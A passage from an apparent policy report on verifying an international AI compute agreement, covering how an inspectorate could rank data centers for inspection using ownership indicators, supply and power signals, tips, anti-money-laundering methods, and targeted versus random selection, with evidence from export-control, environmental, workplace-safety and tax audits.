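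Military customers may have stronger reasons to hide their work. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) cites a New York Times report that China's armed forces sought advanced Nvidia chips before and after American export controls began. The chips were reportedly for units that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design war games. The report is evidence of demand for restricted chips, but it doesn't show that a site with a military tenant is more likely to break an agreement on AI training. Armed forces also use ordinary cloud services for payroll and logistics.

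Resellers cause a different problem because the cloud company may know only the firm that pays the bill. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask who the contractual customer is, who benefits from the computing and whether an intermediary is training a model for someone else. Reselling is normal, so the indicator should be a reseller that buys a lot of computing power and won't identify its large users, even in confidence.

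### What operators could declare in confidence

Operators will object that their customer lists are trade secrets, but they already have to give regulators some of this information. For exempt shipments to the five countries, sellers must file monthly reports listing the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination, the product, its computing power and the quantity, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An inspectorate could ask operators to name their ultimate owners but describe their customers only in broad categories. The form below is invented.

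| Item | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Customers with access to at least 1,000 H100-equivalents | None; one; two to five; more than five |
| Largest customer's share of the site's computing power | Under 25%; 25% to 50%; over 50% |
| Types of large customer | AI developer; other company; civilian government; military; reseller |
| Main uses | Training; running finished models; recommender systems; scientific work |
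| Changes since the last declaration | New controlling owner; new large customer; new main use |

The operator would not have to reveal prices, model designs or the names of small customers. It could keep the names of large customers at the site, where inspectors would compare them with contracts and bills during a visit. But even broad categories can identify a customer. If a country has only one frontier developer, a form stating that a frontier developer rents more than half of a data center there would probably reveal which company it is. The inspectorate would therefore have to keep the forms confidential, and after the attack in Bahrain, governments would have an obvious reason to insist on this for sites with military customers.

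The categories also need precise definitions. The American rule exempts recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, but Legal 500 notes that the exemption doesn't cover systems that include generative models. Without such a limit, an operator could describe a large training run as work on a recommender.

### How the United States chooses whom to check

The BIS, which enforces American export controls, carries out end-use checks, in which an official visits a foreign company before the agency grants a licence or after the goods arrive. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, 1,786 of them after shipment. These cover all controlled goods, not just accelerators. The agency's summary of the year doesn't give the results, but Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025) describes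 a new law that requires annual reports to congressional committees, including on end-use checks.

The agency can check only a small part of the trade. It had 11 export control officers worldwide in December 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Officers carried out about 88% of the 2025 checks, so if their number had stayed the same, they would have averaged almost 150 checks each that year. An audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) found that post-shipment checks covered less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year.

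The BIS is supposed to choose which transactions to check by risk. It issues an annual targeting strategy, and its specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for suspicious transactions. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined checks related to Russia and Belarus and found that most of the specialists interviewed did not know or use the main targeting guide. One searched transactions that were 12 months old, and another went back five years. Some looked up a company's past violations, while others didn't mention doing so consistently. None of them carried out a risk assessment or kept records of the analysis behind their choices.

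| Fiscal year | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |

An unfavourable rating means the officer found signs of a violation, such as unauthorised use of the goods or their diversion to another user or place. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, for example because the company would not cooperate or nobody could establish what had happened to the goods. Over the two years, 38 of 676 checks (6%) were unfavourable. If every unverified check had also involved a violation, the figure would be 20%.

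The share of unfavourable ratings rose from 1% in 2022 to 7% in 2023. Specialists may have become better at choosing companies, or smuggling may have increased. The ratings don't show which warning signs worked, because the specialists didn't record why they chose each company.

The agency has given exporters its own warning signs for data centers. Guidance from May 2025 told them to look more closely at sites above 10 MW. That threshold measures size, and it would miss many sites that now exceed the limit for remote access. The November rule added refusal to identify customers, which is a more promising sign because it depends on what the operator does.

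The BIS also approves trusted foreign companies in advance under its validated end-user programme, so exporters don't need a separate licence for each shipment to them. The November rule abolished the data center version but kept the general programme. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a separate exception for transactions in the United Arab Emirates that involve only preapproved entities. An inspectorate could similarly visit operators with a good record less often. It should review that decision after any change of owner or main customer, because the record predates the change.

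### Do these indicators predict violations?

No published study appears to have measured whether any of these ownership or customer indicators predicts violations at data centers. The known smuggling cases fit some of the indicators, but investigators may have noticed those buyers because they looked suspicious. To judge an indicator, an inspectorate would also need to know how many compliant companies share it. For example, being new and having an obscure owner might be common among smugglers but almost as common among honest cloud start-ups.

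The State Department checks buyers of American weapons under a programme called Blue Lantern. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, more than a third of the cases it closed in the 2024 fiscal year were unfavourable, and slightly fewer in 2025. That is several times the rate in the Russia-related checks, but the two programmes cover different goods and buyers, and their ratings may not mean the same thing. Neither programme's figure comes with a comparison group of buyers whom officials considered low-risk.

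Until someone collects that evidence, an inspectorate could reasonably use a refusal to name owners or large customers to decide whom to question first. It would have much less reason to give a recent takeover or a military tenant more weight than a large unexplained gap in the accelerator count. Before each visit, it should also record which indicators are present, which takes almost no effort. With such records, the BIS could have tested its own warning signs on 676 cases.

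## How can separate signals be combined into one ranking?

An inspectorate might have a gap in the supply records at one site, an odd power reading at another and an anonymous tip about a third. To decide which to visit first, it has to put this evidence on one scale. It needs to estimate how likely a violation is at each site and how much harm one would do there.

### Chance and consequence

Multiplying the two estimates gives the expected harm, measured in this invented example by the number of H100s the operator could misuse.

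| Site | Chance of a violation | H100s it could misuse | Chance × H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: large training campus | 0.5% | 100,000 | 500 |
| B: rented training cluster | 5% | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| C: new cloud company | 15% | 2,000 | 300 |
| D: small site that won't name its owner | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |

Ranking by chance alone gives the order D, C, B, A, and ranking by harm alone gives the reverse. Ranking by the product of the two puts B first, although B leads neither of the other lists. The OPCW's relevance score, which mostly reflects how useful a plant would be to a cheat, is closer to a ranking by harm.

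The product is useful only if harm is measured well, and the right measure depends on the agreement's limit. Under a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, even site D could complete a banned run in a little over three weeks. If one completed run does the same harm wherever it happens, the inspectorate should then rank the four sites by probability alone. Under a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, site D would need about 63 years and site A less than eight months, so site D hardly matters.

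The chance of a violation is much harder to estimate than the harm.

### How one signal changes the chance

Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 declared sites, of which 20 are in violation. The inspectorate can carry out 50 inspections a year, and an inspection always detects a violation if there is one. These numbers are invented, and a real inspectorate would not know how many sites were in violation.

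Of the 1,000 sites, 20 are in violation, a base rate of 2%. The inspectorate flags every site with a large unexplained gap in its supply records. This flags 12 of the 20 violators, but also 98 of the 980 compliant sites. Of the 110 flagged sites, 12 are in violation, or 10.9%. Of the 890 unflagged sites, 8 are in violation, or 0.9%.

Using odds gives the same answer and makes it easier to add more evidence. The odds of a violation start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The flag appears at 60% of violators and 10% of compliant sites, so it is six times as likely at a violator. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio gives 6 to 49, which is a probability of 6 ÷ (6 + 49), or 10.9%.

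The chance that a flagged site is a violator depends partly on how common violators are, so it can differ from 60% even if the flag catches 60% of violators. INFORMS (2025), a professional society for operations research, warns bank investigators about overlooking this, a mistake called base-rate neglect. Its example is a 99% accurate test for a disease that 1% of people have. If the test is equally accurate for sick and healthy people, testing 10,000 of them produces 99 true positives and 99 false ones, so a person who tests positive has a 50% chance of having the disease.

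A flagged site is therefore still very probably compliant, although inspectors should visit it before an unflagged one.

### Adding a second signal

Suppose the inspectorate also has power readings from each site. An anomaly appears at 60% of violators and 20% of compliant sites, so it is three times as likely at a violator. If anomalies are independent of the supply flag, an anomaly at a flagged site raises the odds of a violation from 6:49 to 18:49, or a 26.9% chance.

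| Signals at the site | Violators | Compliant sites | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 7.2 | 19.6 | 26.9% |
| Supply flag only | 4.8 | 78.4 | 5.8% |
| Power anomaly only | 4.8 | 176.4 | 2.6% |
| Neither | 3.2 | 705.6 | 0.5% |

The counts are averages, so they include fractions of a site. A normal power reading is evidence too, since it lowers the chance at a flagged site from 10.9% to 5.8%. An inspectorate that recorded only bad signs would rank such sites too high.

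This multiplication gives the wrong odds when two signals come from the same records. For example, one flag might compare the supplier's shipments with the operator's declaration, while another compares customs data with the same declaration. If the customs data were copied from the supplier's invoices, one typing error would set off both flags. Multiplying by six twice would give odds of 36 to 49, or a 42% chance of a violation. But the second flag would appear whenever the first did, so it would add no information, and the chance would still be 10.9%.

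Partial overlap is harder to notice. Suppose the second signal still appears at 12 of the 20 violators and 196 of the 980 compliant sites, but 10 of those violators and 49 of those compliant sites already have the supply flag. Overall, the second signal is still three times as likely to appear at a violator as at a compliant site. Yet only 10 of the 59 sites with both signals are in violation, or 16.9% instead of 26.9%. The second signal's added value depends on how well it separates violators from compliant sites *among those that already have the first*.

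Even signals from unrelated organisations can have the same cause. A site that is expanding may have accelerators it has not yet declared and unusual power use while engineers test them. Because an expansion could innocently explain both signals, the inspectorate should check for one before multiplying the signals together.

Combining sources is still worthwhile. Harack and colleagues argue that every verification tool is imperfect, so inspectors often need to combine tools so that one makes up for another's weakness. For example, a steady 10 MW load could belong to a smelter or a data center, but a delivery of several thousand accelerators to the same address would remove most of the doubt.

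A reasonable working rule is to sort signals into families, such as supply records, power, ownership and tips. The inspectorate would count only the strongest signal in each family and multiply those values across families. This discards some evidence, but it prevents a single invoice that shows up in five records from putting a site at the top of the list.

### Points, models or experts?

A fixed points formula is the simplest way to apply these ratios. If each point doubles the odds, a ratio of six becomes about 2.6 points and a ratio of three about 1.6. Adding the points then has the same effect as multiplying the ratios. Rounding to 2.5 and 1.5 makes little difference, lowering the estimate for a site with both signals from 26.9% to 24.6%.

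A points formula always produces the same score from the same facts, and an auditor can recalculate it. But nobody has measured the ratios for AI sites, so the points would be informed guesses. A formula also can't account for evidence that its designers did not expect.

A statistical model could estimate the ratios, and how far the signals overlap, from the results of past inspections. No such results exist, because no AI inspections have taken place under an international agreement.

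*Project Hertha*, by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, suggests how much labelled past cases can improve a ranking. It simulated a year of payments among 1.8 million bank accounts, 1% of which belonged to money launderers. It then tested models that used only limited data from the payment system, each flagging the 1% of accounts that looked riskiest. Models trained on labelled cases found 39% of the illicit accounts. Models that looked for unusual patterns without labelled cases found 6%, and 92% to 95% of the accounts they flagged were innocent.

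Flagging accounts at random would have found about 1%, so looking for unusual patterns did better than chance. But an AI inspectorate would start in this weaker position, and many unusual data centers are only new or badly run. It would also learn slowly, because fifty random inspections a year would find one violation on average in the illustration. After a decade it would have about ten examples, far too few to set weights for a dozen signals.

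Simulated violations could fill part of the gap, and *Project Hertha* lists them among the ways to start. The money laundering schemes it simulated were based on published reports, academic work and expert advice. A model trained on simulated violations learns to detect the methods its designers expect cheats to use, and real cheats may avoid those methods.

Experts can weigh unusual evidence that a formula doesn't cover. For example, an analyst who knows that a company never buys spare parts in advance may notice a suspicious order that no model would flag. However, experts disagree with each other and often don't record their reasons, as auditors found with the specialists who choose American export checks. An inspectorate could ask two analysts to write down separately how much more likely the evidence is at a violating site than at a compliant one, before either sees the site's score.

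A new inspectorate should probably begin with a short points formula and let analysts move a site up or down if they give a written reason. It could train a model later, once it had enough results to test whether the model did better.

Banks already combine fixed rules with trained models. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a bank that was testing a system in which 70 to 100 fixed rules raise alerts. For some of the simpler rules, a trained model gives each alert a score from 1 to 100. The bank automatically closes the lowest-scoring alerts, and a dedicated team reviews the closures. The review team is worth copying, because without it nobody would discover which real cases the model had dismissed. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) also applies a model to alerts from fixed rules, and notes that every alert can still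 be explained by the rule that raised it.

### How much is a tip worth?

Tips are harder to score than records because someone chooses to send them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that five include whistleblower protection and four include human intelligence or interviews. An inspectorate would need to judge how reliable each tip's source is, how independent the tip is of other evidence, and how likely it is that someone is lying.

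| Source | Reliability | Independence | Deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | May have excellent satellites or informants, but outsiders often can't check them | Allies may pass on the same report separately | May want to embarrass a rival or get inspectors into its site |
| Whistleblower | May have seen the violation, or may misunderstand a small part of the work | Usually good, unless several employees repeat one rumour | May have a grudge, want a reward or work for a competitor |
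| Open source | Anyone can check an image or company filing; news reports vary | Articles often copy each other | Someone may forge a document or plant a story |

Military intelligence officers often grade the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of the information. An inspectorate should do the same, because an employee with a good record can pass on a false rumour and an anonymous stranger can send a genuine photograph.

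The chance that a source is lying can matter more than how accurate it would be if honest. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an honest source would report 20% of violators and wrongly report 1% of compliant sites. A tip from this source has a likelihood ratio of 20 and would raise the chance of a violation from 2% to 29%. A dishonest source reports 20% of sites whether or not they are in violation. If there is a 10% chance that the source is dishonest, the ratio falls to about 7, and a tip raises the chance of a violation to only 12%. If there is a 30% chance, the ratio is 3 and the chance of a violation is less than 6%. A detailed and confident report from a hostile government may therefore deserve less weight than a plain supply-record flag.

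Reports, like records, may not be independent of each other. A government may leak a claim to a journalist and later cite the article as confirmation. The inspectorate should trace each report back as far as it can and count reports with the same origin as one. If it cannot trace them, it should assume that similar reports share an origin.

The absence of tips is usually weak evidence of compliance. Baker and colleagues note that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A lack of tips is therefore mildly reassuring at a site where hundreds of engineers would have had to know about a violation, but it means very little at one where five trusted employees could run the whole operation.

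A government will sometimes send a tip but refuse to reveal its source. Baker and colleagues list this as a weakness of national intelligence, which is harder for third parties to verify. The inspectorate could ask for a detail that it can check without learning the source, such as the date of a delivery or the position of an undeclared hall. If a supplier's records or a satellite image confirm the detail, the inspectorate can score that evidence instead of the tip. It should first check that the detail was not already public, because anyone could include a known fact to make a false story more convincing.

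If the inspectorate cannot check anything in a tip, it could still give the tip a small, capped weight. If the cap allowed a tip to double the odds at most, the chance at an ordinary site would rise from 2% to no more than 3.9%, well below the 10.9% at a site with a supply flag. An unsupported tip could then decide which of two similar sites ranks higher, but it could not lift an otherwise ordinary site above one with a supply flag. Other governments would probably dispute even that much influence.

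Because of the ceiling, the inspectorate would give too little weight to some true tips from sources whose exposure could get someone killed. It can reduce this problem by recording each provider's tips and what later inspections found, and by raising the ceiling for reliable providers, such as a government whose unsupported tips proved correct eight times out of ten.

### Would "AML for AI" work?

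Banks have spent decades combining weak signals to detect money laundering. A short blog post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, proposes applying these anti-money laundering (AML) methods to detect large AI training runs or preparations for them. The proposed database would link public information about AI infrastructure, including company ownership, hardware purchases, shipping, construction, energy, hiring, satellite images and water use.

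Linking records could reveal a pattern that none of them shows alone. For example, three new companies might each buy a modest number of accelerators, but share a director and have their orders delivered to the same warehouse, which has a new grid connection.

The post calls the idea "very raw" and says GPT suggested the data sources. Several of them would be of little use. The US government's electricity data browser gives totals for states and power plants, not for individual customers. Free images from the main Copernicus satellites have a resolution of about 10 metres, which is far too coarse to identify cooling equipment. Many of the other sources cover only the United States. A serious version would need confidential records from suppliers, utilities and cloud companies.

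Tests in banking suggest that pooling data across institutions helps, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* found in simulations that joint analysis could detect up to three times as much complex laundering as existing methods, with up to 80% fewer false positives. It compared new models that used shared data against older rules applied at each bank separately, so better models may explain part of the gain. *Project Hertha* used equivalent models with and without data from the payment system. Banks working alone found 44% of illicit accounts, and 49% when they also had the payment system's risk scores. The gain was larger for laundering patterns absent from the training data, where detection rose from 33% to 41%.

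False alarms are the main problem. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) reports that more than 98% of money-laundering alarms can be false, and *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization* gives a range of 95% to 98%. These are shares of alarms, not of innocent customers. In the 1,000-site illustration, the supply flag picks out only 10% of compliant sites, but 89% of the sites it flags are false alarms because there are so many compliant sites.

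The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* covers 19 American banks, which in 2017 reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that tracked follow-up, a median of 4% of reports led to questions from law enforcement. If that rate held at all 19, about one alert in 600 would have led to a question. The institute represents banks that want lighter reporting duties, and a report without follow-up may still have been correct. Even so, an inspectorate with 50 visits a year could not work through a list in which so few alerts led to follow-up.

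False alarms would be the biggest problem in a search for undeclared sites, because the system would have to screen a huge number of ordinary businesses. Suppose 10 of 100,000 large buildings hide a cluster, and the system catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging just 1% of the rest. It would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. On a list of declared sites, a much larger share of its flags would be correct because violators are less rare there.

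More data might not help. American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it looks suspicious. According to GAO, the congressional audit office, they filed about 167 million such reports from 2014 to 2023. RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) notes that law enforcement looked at about 5.4% of them in the main government database.

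Investigators do find the collected records useful once they have a suspect. In 2025, IRS criminal investigators searched bank reports in 94% of their cases, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026). A search may find nothing, but based on this figure, "AML for AI" might be put to better use if inspectors started with a supply gap or a credible tip and then looked up the companies, addresses and shipments connected to it.

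Bank records could be among the first signals to include. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared use financial intelligence, but American officials already use it to enforce export controls. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, identified 333 bank reports, covering almost $1 billion in suspicious activity, that responded to its alerts about Russian evasion of these controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses such reports in its investigations, including some that involve advanced semiconductors.

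An inspectorate would have a large advantage over banks because its inspectors would visit the site and could record whether the signal had been right. Banks generally receive little feedback on what they report, according to *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*. Without such feedback, a system can grow for years without anyone knowing whether it works. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Anti-money laundering checks serious consequences for citizens unknown benefits* (2026) found that Dutch banks' reports rose from nearly 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024, but nobody could say how many involved laundering. Of the reports it examined, 61.8% concerned people with foreign-sounding surnames. The auditors could not explain why, and without evidence that the checks worked, they could not say whether the difference was justified.

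Pooling also needs a legal basis. Five Dutch banks had built a joint system to monitor transactions, but it conflicted with new European Union rules, according to Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*. O'Donoghue's *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* reports that the banks then decided to close it. Governments that want an inspectorate to link suppliers' invoices with electricity bills and customer contracts should therefore write that power, and its limits, into the agreement before anyone builds the database.

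## Does targeting find more violations than random selection?

In the invented example of 1,000 declared sites, 20 are in violation and the inspectorate can make 50 visits a year. If it chose the 50 sites at random, it would find one violator on average, and in about one year in three it would find none. If it chose them at random from the 110 sites with a supply flag, 12 of which are violators, it would find about 5.5 on average (50 × 12 ÷ 110). If it also had power readings, it could raise the average to about 8.5 by first visiting the 27 or so sites with both signals, then using the remaining visits on other sites with a supply flag.

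The example assumes above all that operators don't react to the rule. A violator who learned that supply gaps make an inspection more likely might change its records to hide the gap, which would make the flag less useful. The example also assumes that a visit always detects a violation, that every visit costs the same and that all violations matter equally.

Targeting sites with an uninformative flag would find as many violators, on average, as random selection. If the flag appeared at 10% of violators and 10% of compliant sites, flagged sites would have the same 2% base rate as all the others, and 50 visits to them would find an average of one violator. Targeting finds fewer violators than random selection only if the flag is rarer at violators than at compliant sites, which could happen if violators kept tidier records.

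### Gains observed in the field

The best field test comes from hazardous waste inspections. *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting* (Greenstone, 2018) describes a model that University of Chicago researchers developed with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They trained it on 15 years of records, including each facility's location, industry and past violations. It estimated how likely an inspection was to find a severe violation at each site that produces large amounts of hazardous waste.

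The EPA and the model each chose half of the facilities to inspect, according to Bay Area Science. In the preliminary results, inspectors found severe violations at 22% of the EPA's choices and 40% of the model's. The EPA made about 1,190 of these inspections in the 2017 fiscal year. Greenstone calculates that at the 40% rate it could have found 214 more severe violators, or found as many as at the 22% rate with 535 fewer inspections.

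Later accounts report similar gains. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* reports a 79% higher hit rate, and the University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab reports 82% and adds that the EPA decided to use the model nationwide. But the EPA was already choosing sites it thought risky, so the test compared two kinds of targeting. Without a randomly chosen group, it can't show how much better either method is than random selection.

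In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report an experiment they ran with an environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. It doubled the inspection rate at some industrial plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. J-PAL's summary gives the sample as 960 plants. Plants that received the extra visits complied only slightly more than the others.

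When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten, according to Duflo and colleagues. They think the extra random visits achieved little because they were poorly targeted. In their 2014 working paper, they estimated that the average inspection in the experimental group cost a plant about half as much as one in the comparison group, because random visits were less likely to reach extreme polluters. The extra visits also came on top of the usual ones, which may have left them less to achieve.

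Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate comes from a simulation using a model fitted to the experiment, whereas the small effect of the extra visits was observed. The estimate is still encouraging for a new AI inspectorate, because the Indian regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

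### Gains found in simulations

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces for hazards, ran a programme from 1999 to 2014 that combined targeting with random selection. Each year it listed the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates in a survey, and put the next 7,000 on a second list. If a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on a list, it entered the number it could inspect, and OSHA's software drew that many at random.

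Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used these draws to measure the effect of inspections. Their data covered 16,141 cases, each one workplace on one year's list, and the software had assigned 6,977 of them to inspection. They estimate that an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%.

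In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) also simulated other ways of choosing workplaces to inspect. They found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by visiting the workplaces where their model predicted the largest reduction, and nearly as many by visiting those where it predicted the most injuries. This would have meant up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade. The result was similar when the models used only the data that OSHA would have had at the time.

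Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, is more cautious about the effect of an inspection. In the analysis the researchers specified in advance, the reduction in injuries was 3% to 4% and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The 9% estimate seems to be larger partly because it accounts for workplaces that were not selected in the draw but were inspected in a later year.

Even if the doubling is right, it compares careful targeting with rough targeting, not with pure random selection, because workplaces on OSHA's lists already had several times the average injury rate. Johnson and colleagues also counted injuries prevented, not violations found.

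The simulated gain is much larger for water pollution. American authorities regulate more than 300,000 facilities under the Clean Water Act but can inspect fewer than 10% of them in a year, according to Stanford News (2018). Stanford researchers trained models on past inspections to predict which facilities would fail their next inspection. They estimated that inspecting the facilities with the highest predicted risk would detect more than seven times as many violations as current practice.

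The gain fell to about double when the researchers gave every facility a minimum chance of inspection and accounted for the states' different inspection budgets. An international inspectorate would probably work under similar constraints, such as a limit on visits to each country, so the lower figure is the better guide.

Simulations can also be too pessimistic. The hazardous-waste model's predicted gain on past data was 46%, but *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* reports a 79% gain in the field. This one success doesn't show that other simulations are reliable. The same research programme estimates that its Clean Air Act model could almost double detection, and J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* describes a proposal to test that model in a randomised trial.

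### Tax audits by score and by chance

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses random and targeted audits side by side. Its National Research Program takes a stratified random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year, dividing taxpayers into groups and drawing at random within each. Auditors check these returns almost line by line. The first sample contained 46,007 returns, and the IRS selected 89% of them for a field audit, so the programme is expensive.

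Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the IRS uses the results of random audits to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to build a score that predicts which returns an audit would change significantly. Returns with a high score are more likely to receive an ordinary audit. The IRS doesn't use those ordinary audits to build the score, so it learns which returns are suspicious by auditing people it had no particular reason to suspect.

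The score's record is mixed. The Tax Adviser (2013) reports that in the 2011 fiscal year, 50% of partnership audits chosen by score led to no change, as did 62% of S corporation audits chosen the same way (an S corporation's owners pay the tax on its profits). For all audits of these businesses from 2009 to 2011, the figure was roughly 33%, according to the Journal of Accountancy. GAO also found that for returns from the early 1990s, audits chosen in other ways generally had lower no-change rates than those chosen by score. The IRS used other sources when they looked more promising, so the audits chosen by score may have been the harder cases.

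TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, later found that in most categories the highest-scoring returns did not yield more additional tax than lower-scoring ones. The IRS disagreed and said its random audits supported the score.

The measure is also imperfect. GAO points out that an audit can count as a "change" because the taxpayer never answered the IRS's letters. An AI inspectorate should therefore record missing paperwork separately from confirmed violations. Otherwise it could raise its hit rate by visiting badly organised operators.

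### What inspectors miss by visiting only suspects

Suppose the inspectorate in the 1,000-site example visits only flagged sites. It would never find the eight violators without a flag. Every violator in its records would have a supply gap, so the flag would seem to catch all violators when it catches only 60%.

A model trained on those records would also miss violators without a flag, because it would have no examples of them. If half the violators then found a way to cheat without leaving a supply gap, the hit rate would drop, and the inspectorate might conclude that compliance had improved.

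The hazardous-waste model had this selective-data problem. Its training data covered only about 2% of sites, all of which somebody had chosen to inspect, so the researchers couldn't tell from past records whether the model would work at other sites. The field test showed whether it worked at the sites the model picked, but not at those that both the model and the EPA rated as safe.

OSHA also inspects some workplaces that don't report high injury rates. Employers report their own injuries, so a low rate could mean a safe workplace or a false report. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, says OSHA's current targeting list includes some workplaces with low rates and a random sample of those that didn't report. An AI inspectorate could likewise visit a few sites whose declarations matched every record. If inspectors found hidden accelerators at one of them, they would know the records were unreliable.

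### Using one budget to find and to measure

Henderson and colleagues tested whether the IRS could get both benefits from the same audits. They treated the results of random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they already knew what every audit would find. In each simulated year, a selection rule could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000. The choices in the first two years were random, to give the model data to learn from.

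| Selection rule | Unreported tax found | Audits with no change | Average bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted amount first | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Weighted draw | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Weighted draw, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

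The estimate in the last two columns is for the average amount an audit of every return would have found. The spread is the standard deviation of that estimate across repeated runs.

Auditing the tax returns with the highest predicted amounts found 3.4 times as much money as random selection. But the share of audits that found anything rose only from 47% to 64%, so the gain came mostly from finding larger violations. An AI inspectorate that looked only at its hit rate could miss a similar benefit, since finding 50,000 hidden accelerators would count the same as finding 50.

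The rule that found the most money gave a poor estimate of the problem across the whole population. Its data came mainly from returns predicted to be wrong, and the estimate had a bias of 16%. In a variant that chose 10% of its audits at random, the bias fell to 6%.

The weighted draw avoids this bias by giving every return a known chance of selection. A model predicts what each audit would find, and a formula turns the prediction into a weight. The program groups returns with similar weights, draws a group with a probability that rises with its average weight, and picks a return at random from that group. To estimate the total, it divides each result by that return's chance of selection, so a return with a 1-in-10 chance counts as ten returns.

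The method found almost as much money as the best rule. Its estimates were right on average, but in any single run they were much less precise than those from a random sample.

This imprecision would be far worse for an AI inspectorate. Suppose it used 40 of its 50 visits on the 110 flagged sites and the other 10 on the 890 unflagged sites. Each violator it found at a flagged site would count as 2.75 (110 ÷ 40), and each one at an unflagged site would count as 89 (890 ÷ 10). If it found four violators at flagged sites and none at unflagged sites, it would estimate a total of 11. Finding one more at an unflagged site would raise the estimate to 100.

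Over many years the estimates would average 20, which is the true number. But in about nine years out of ten the inspectorate would find no unflagged violators, and its estimate would usually be too low. In the other years the estimate would be about five times too high. The method worked for taxes because the simulated IRS did 600 audits a year and almost half of all returns had something to find.

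### What a small random share can measure

Results from the random share, the part of the inspection budget reserved for random selection, are easier to interpret. If a fraction r of all sites is in violation, the chance that n random visits all find compliant sites is (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. When every visit does find a compliant site, the highest violation rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the value of r that makes this chance 5%. For more than about 30 visits, that rate is close to 3/n.

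| Random visits, all finding compliance | Highest plausible violation rate on a very long list | Most violators on a list of 300 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 76 |
| 50 | 6% | 15 |
| 100 | 3% | 7 |

Ten clean visits are weak evidence of compliance, since a quarter of all sites could still be in violation. Even after 100 clean visits, seven sites on a list of 300 could be in violation.

These limits also assume that inspectors never miss a violation. If they detected only half, 50 clean visits would be consistent with a violation rate of about 12%. The limits would therefore be more reliable for excess accelerators than for forbidden uses of permitted ones, which inspectors would be more likely to miss.

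An inspectorate that makes ten random visits a year could pool five years of results to reach 50 visits, but only if the violation rate stayed roughly the same over that period.

A small random share of inspections is much better at showing that violations are more common than believed. If only one site in 1,000 were in violation, ten random visits would have about a 1% chance of finding one, so finding one would be strong evidence that the true rate was higher. If that site had not been flagged, inspectors could also study how its operator had avoided a flag.

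In the 1,000-site example, making ten of the 50 visits random would reduce the average number of violators found from about 5.5 to 4.6 a year. In return, the inspectorate would get information that might take many years to become precise.

### The best case for each rule

Pure random selection gives every operator a reason to comply. It needs no secret evidence, model or agreed weights, so an inspectorate could use it from the first day.

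Random selection becomes more attractive as the list of sites gets shorter. With 300 sites and 50 visits a year, each site would have a one-in-six chance of a visit in any year and a 60% chance of at least one in five years. The chemical lottery's average of about 4% a year is for a list of thousands of sites. A one-in-six chance each year is a serious risk for an operator that needs to hide something permanently, such as an undeclared hall.

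The case for targeting is strongest when visits are few, violations are rare and some sites matter much more than others. Suppose ten of the 300 sites hold 70% of the computing power (another invented figure). Fifty random visits a year would reach fewer than two of those ten on average. A targeted programme could visit each of them twice and still have 30 visits for the other sites.

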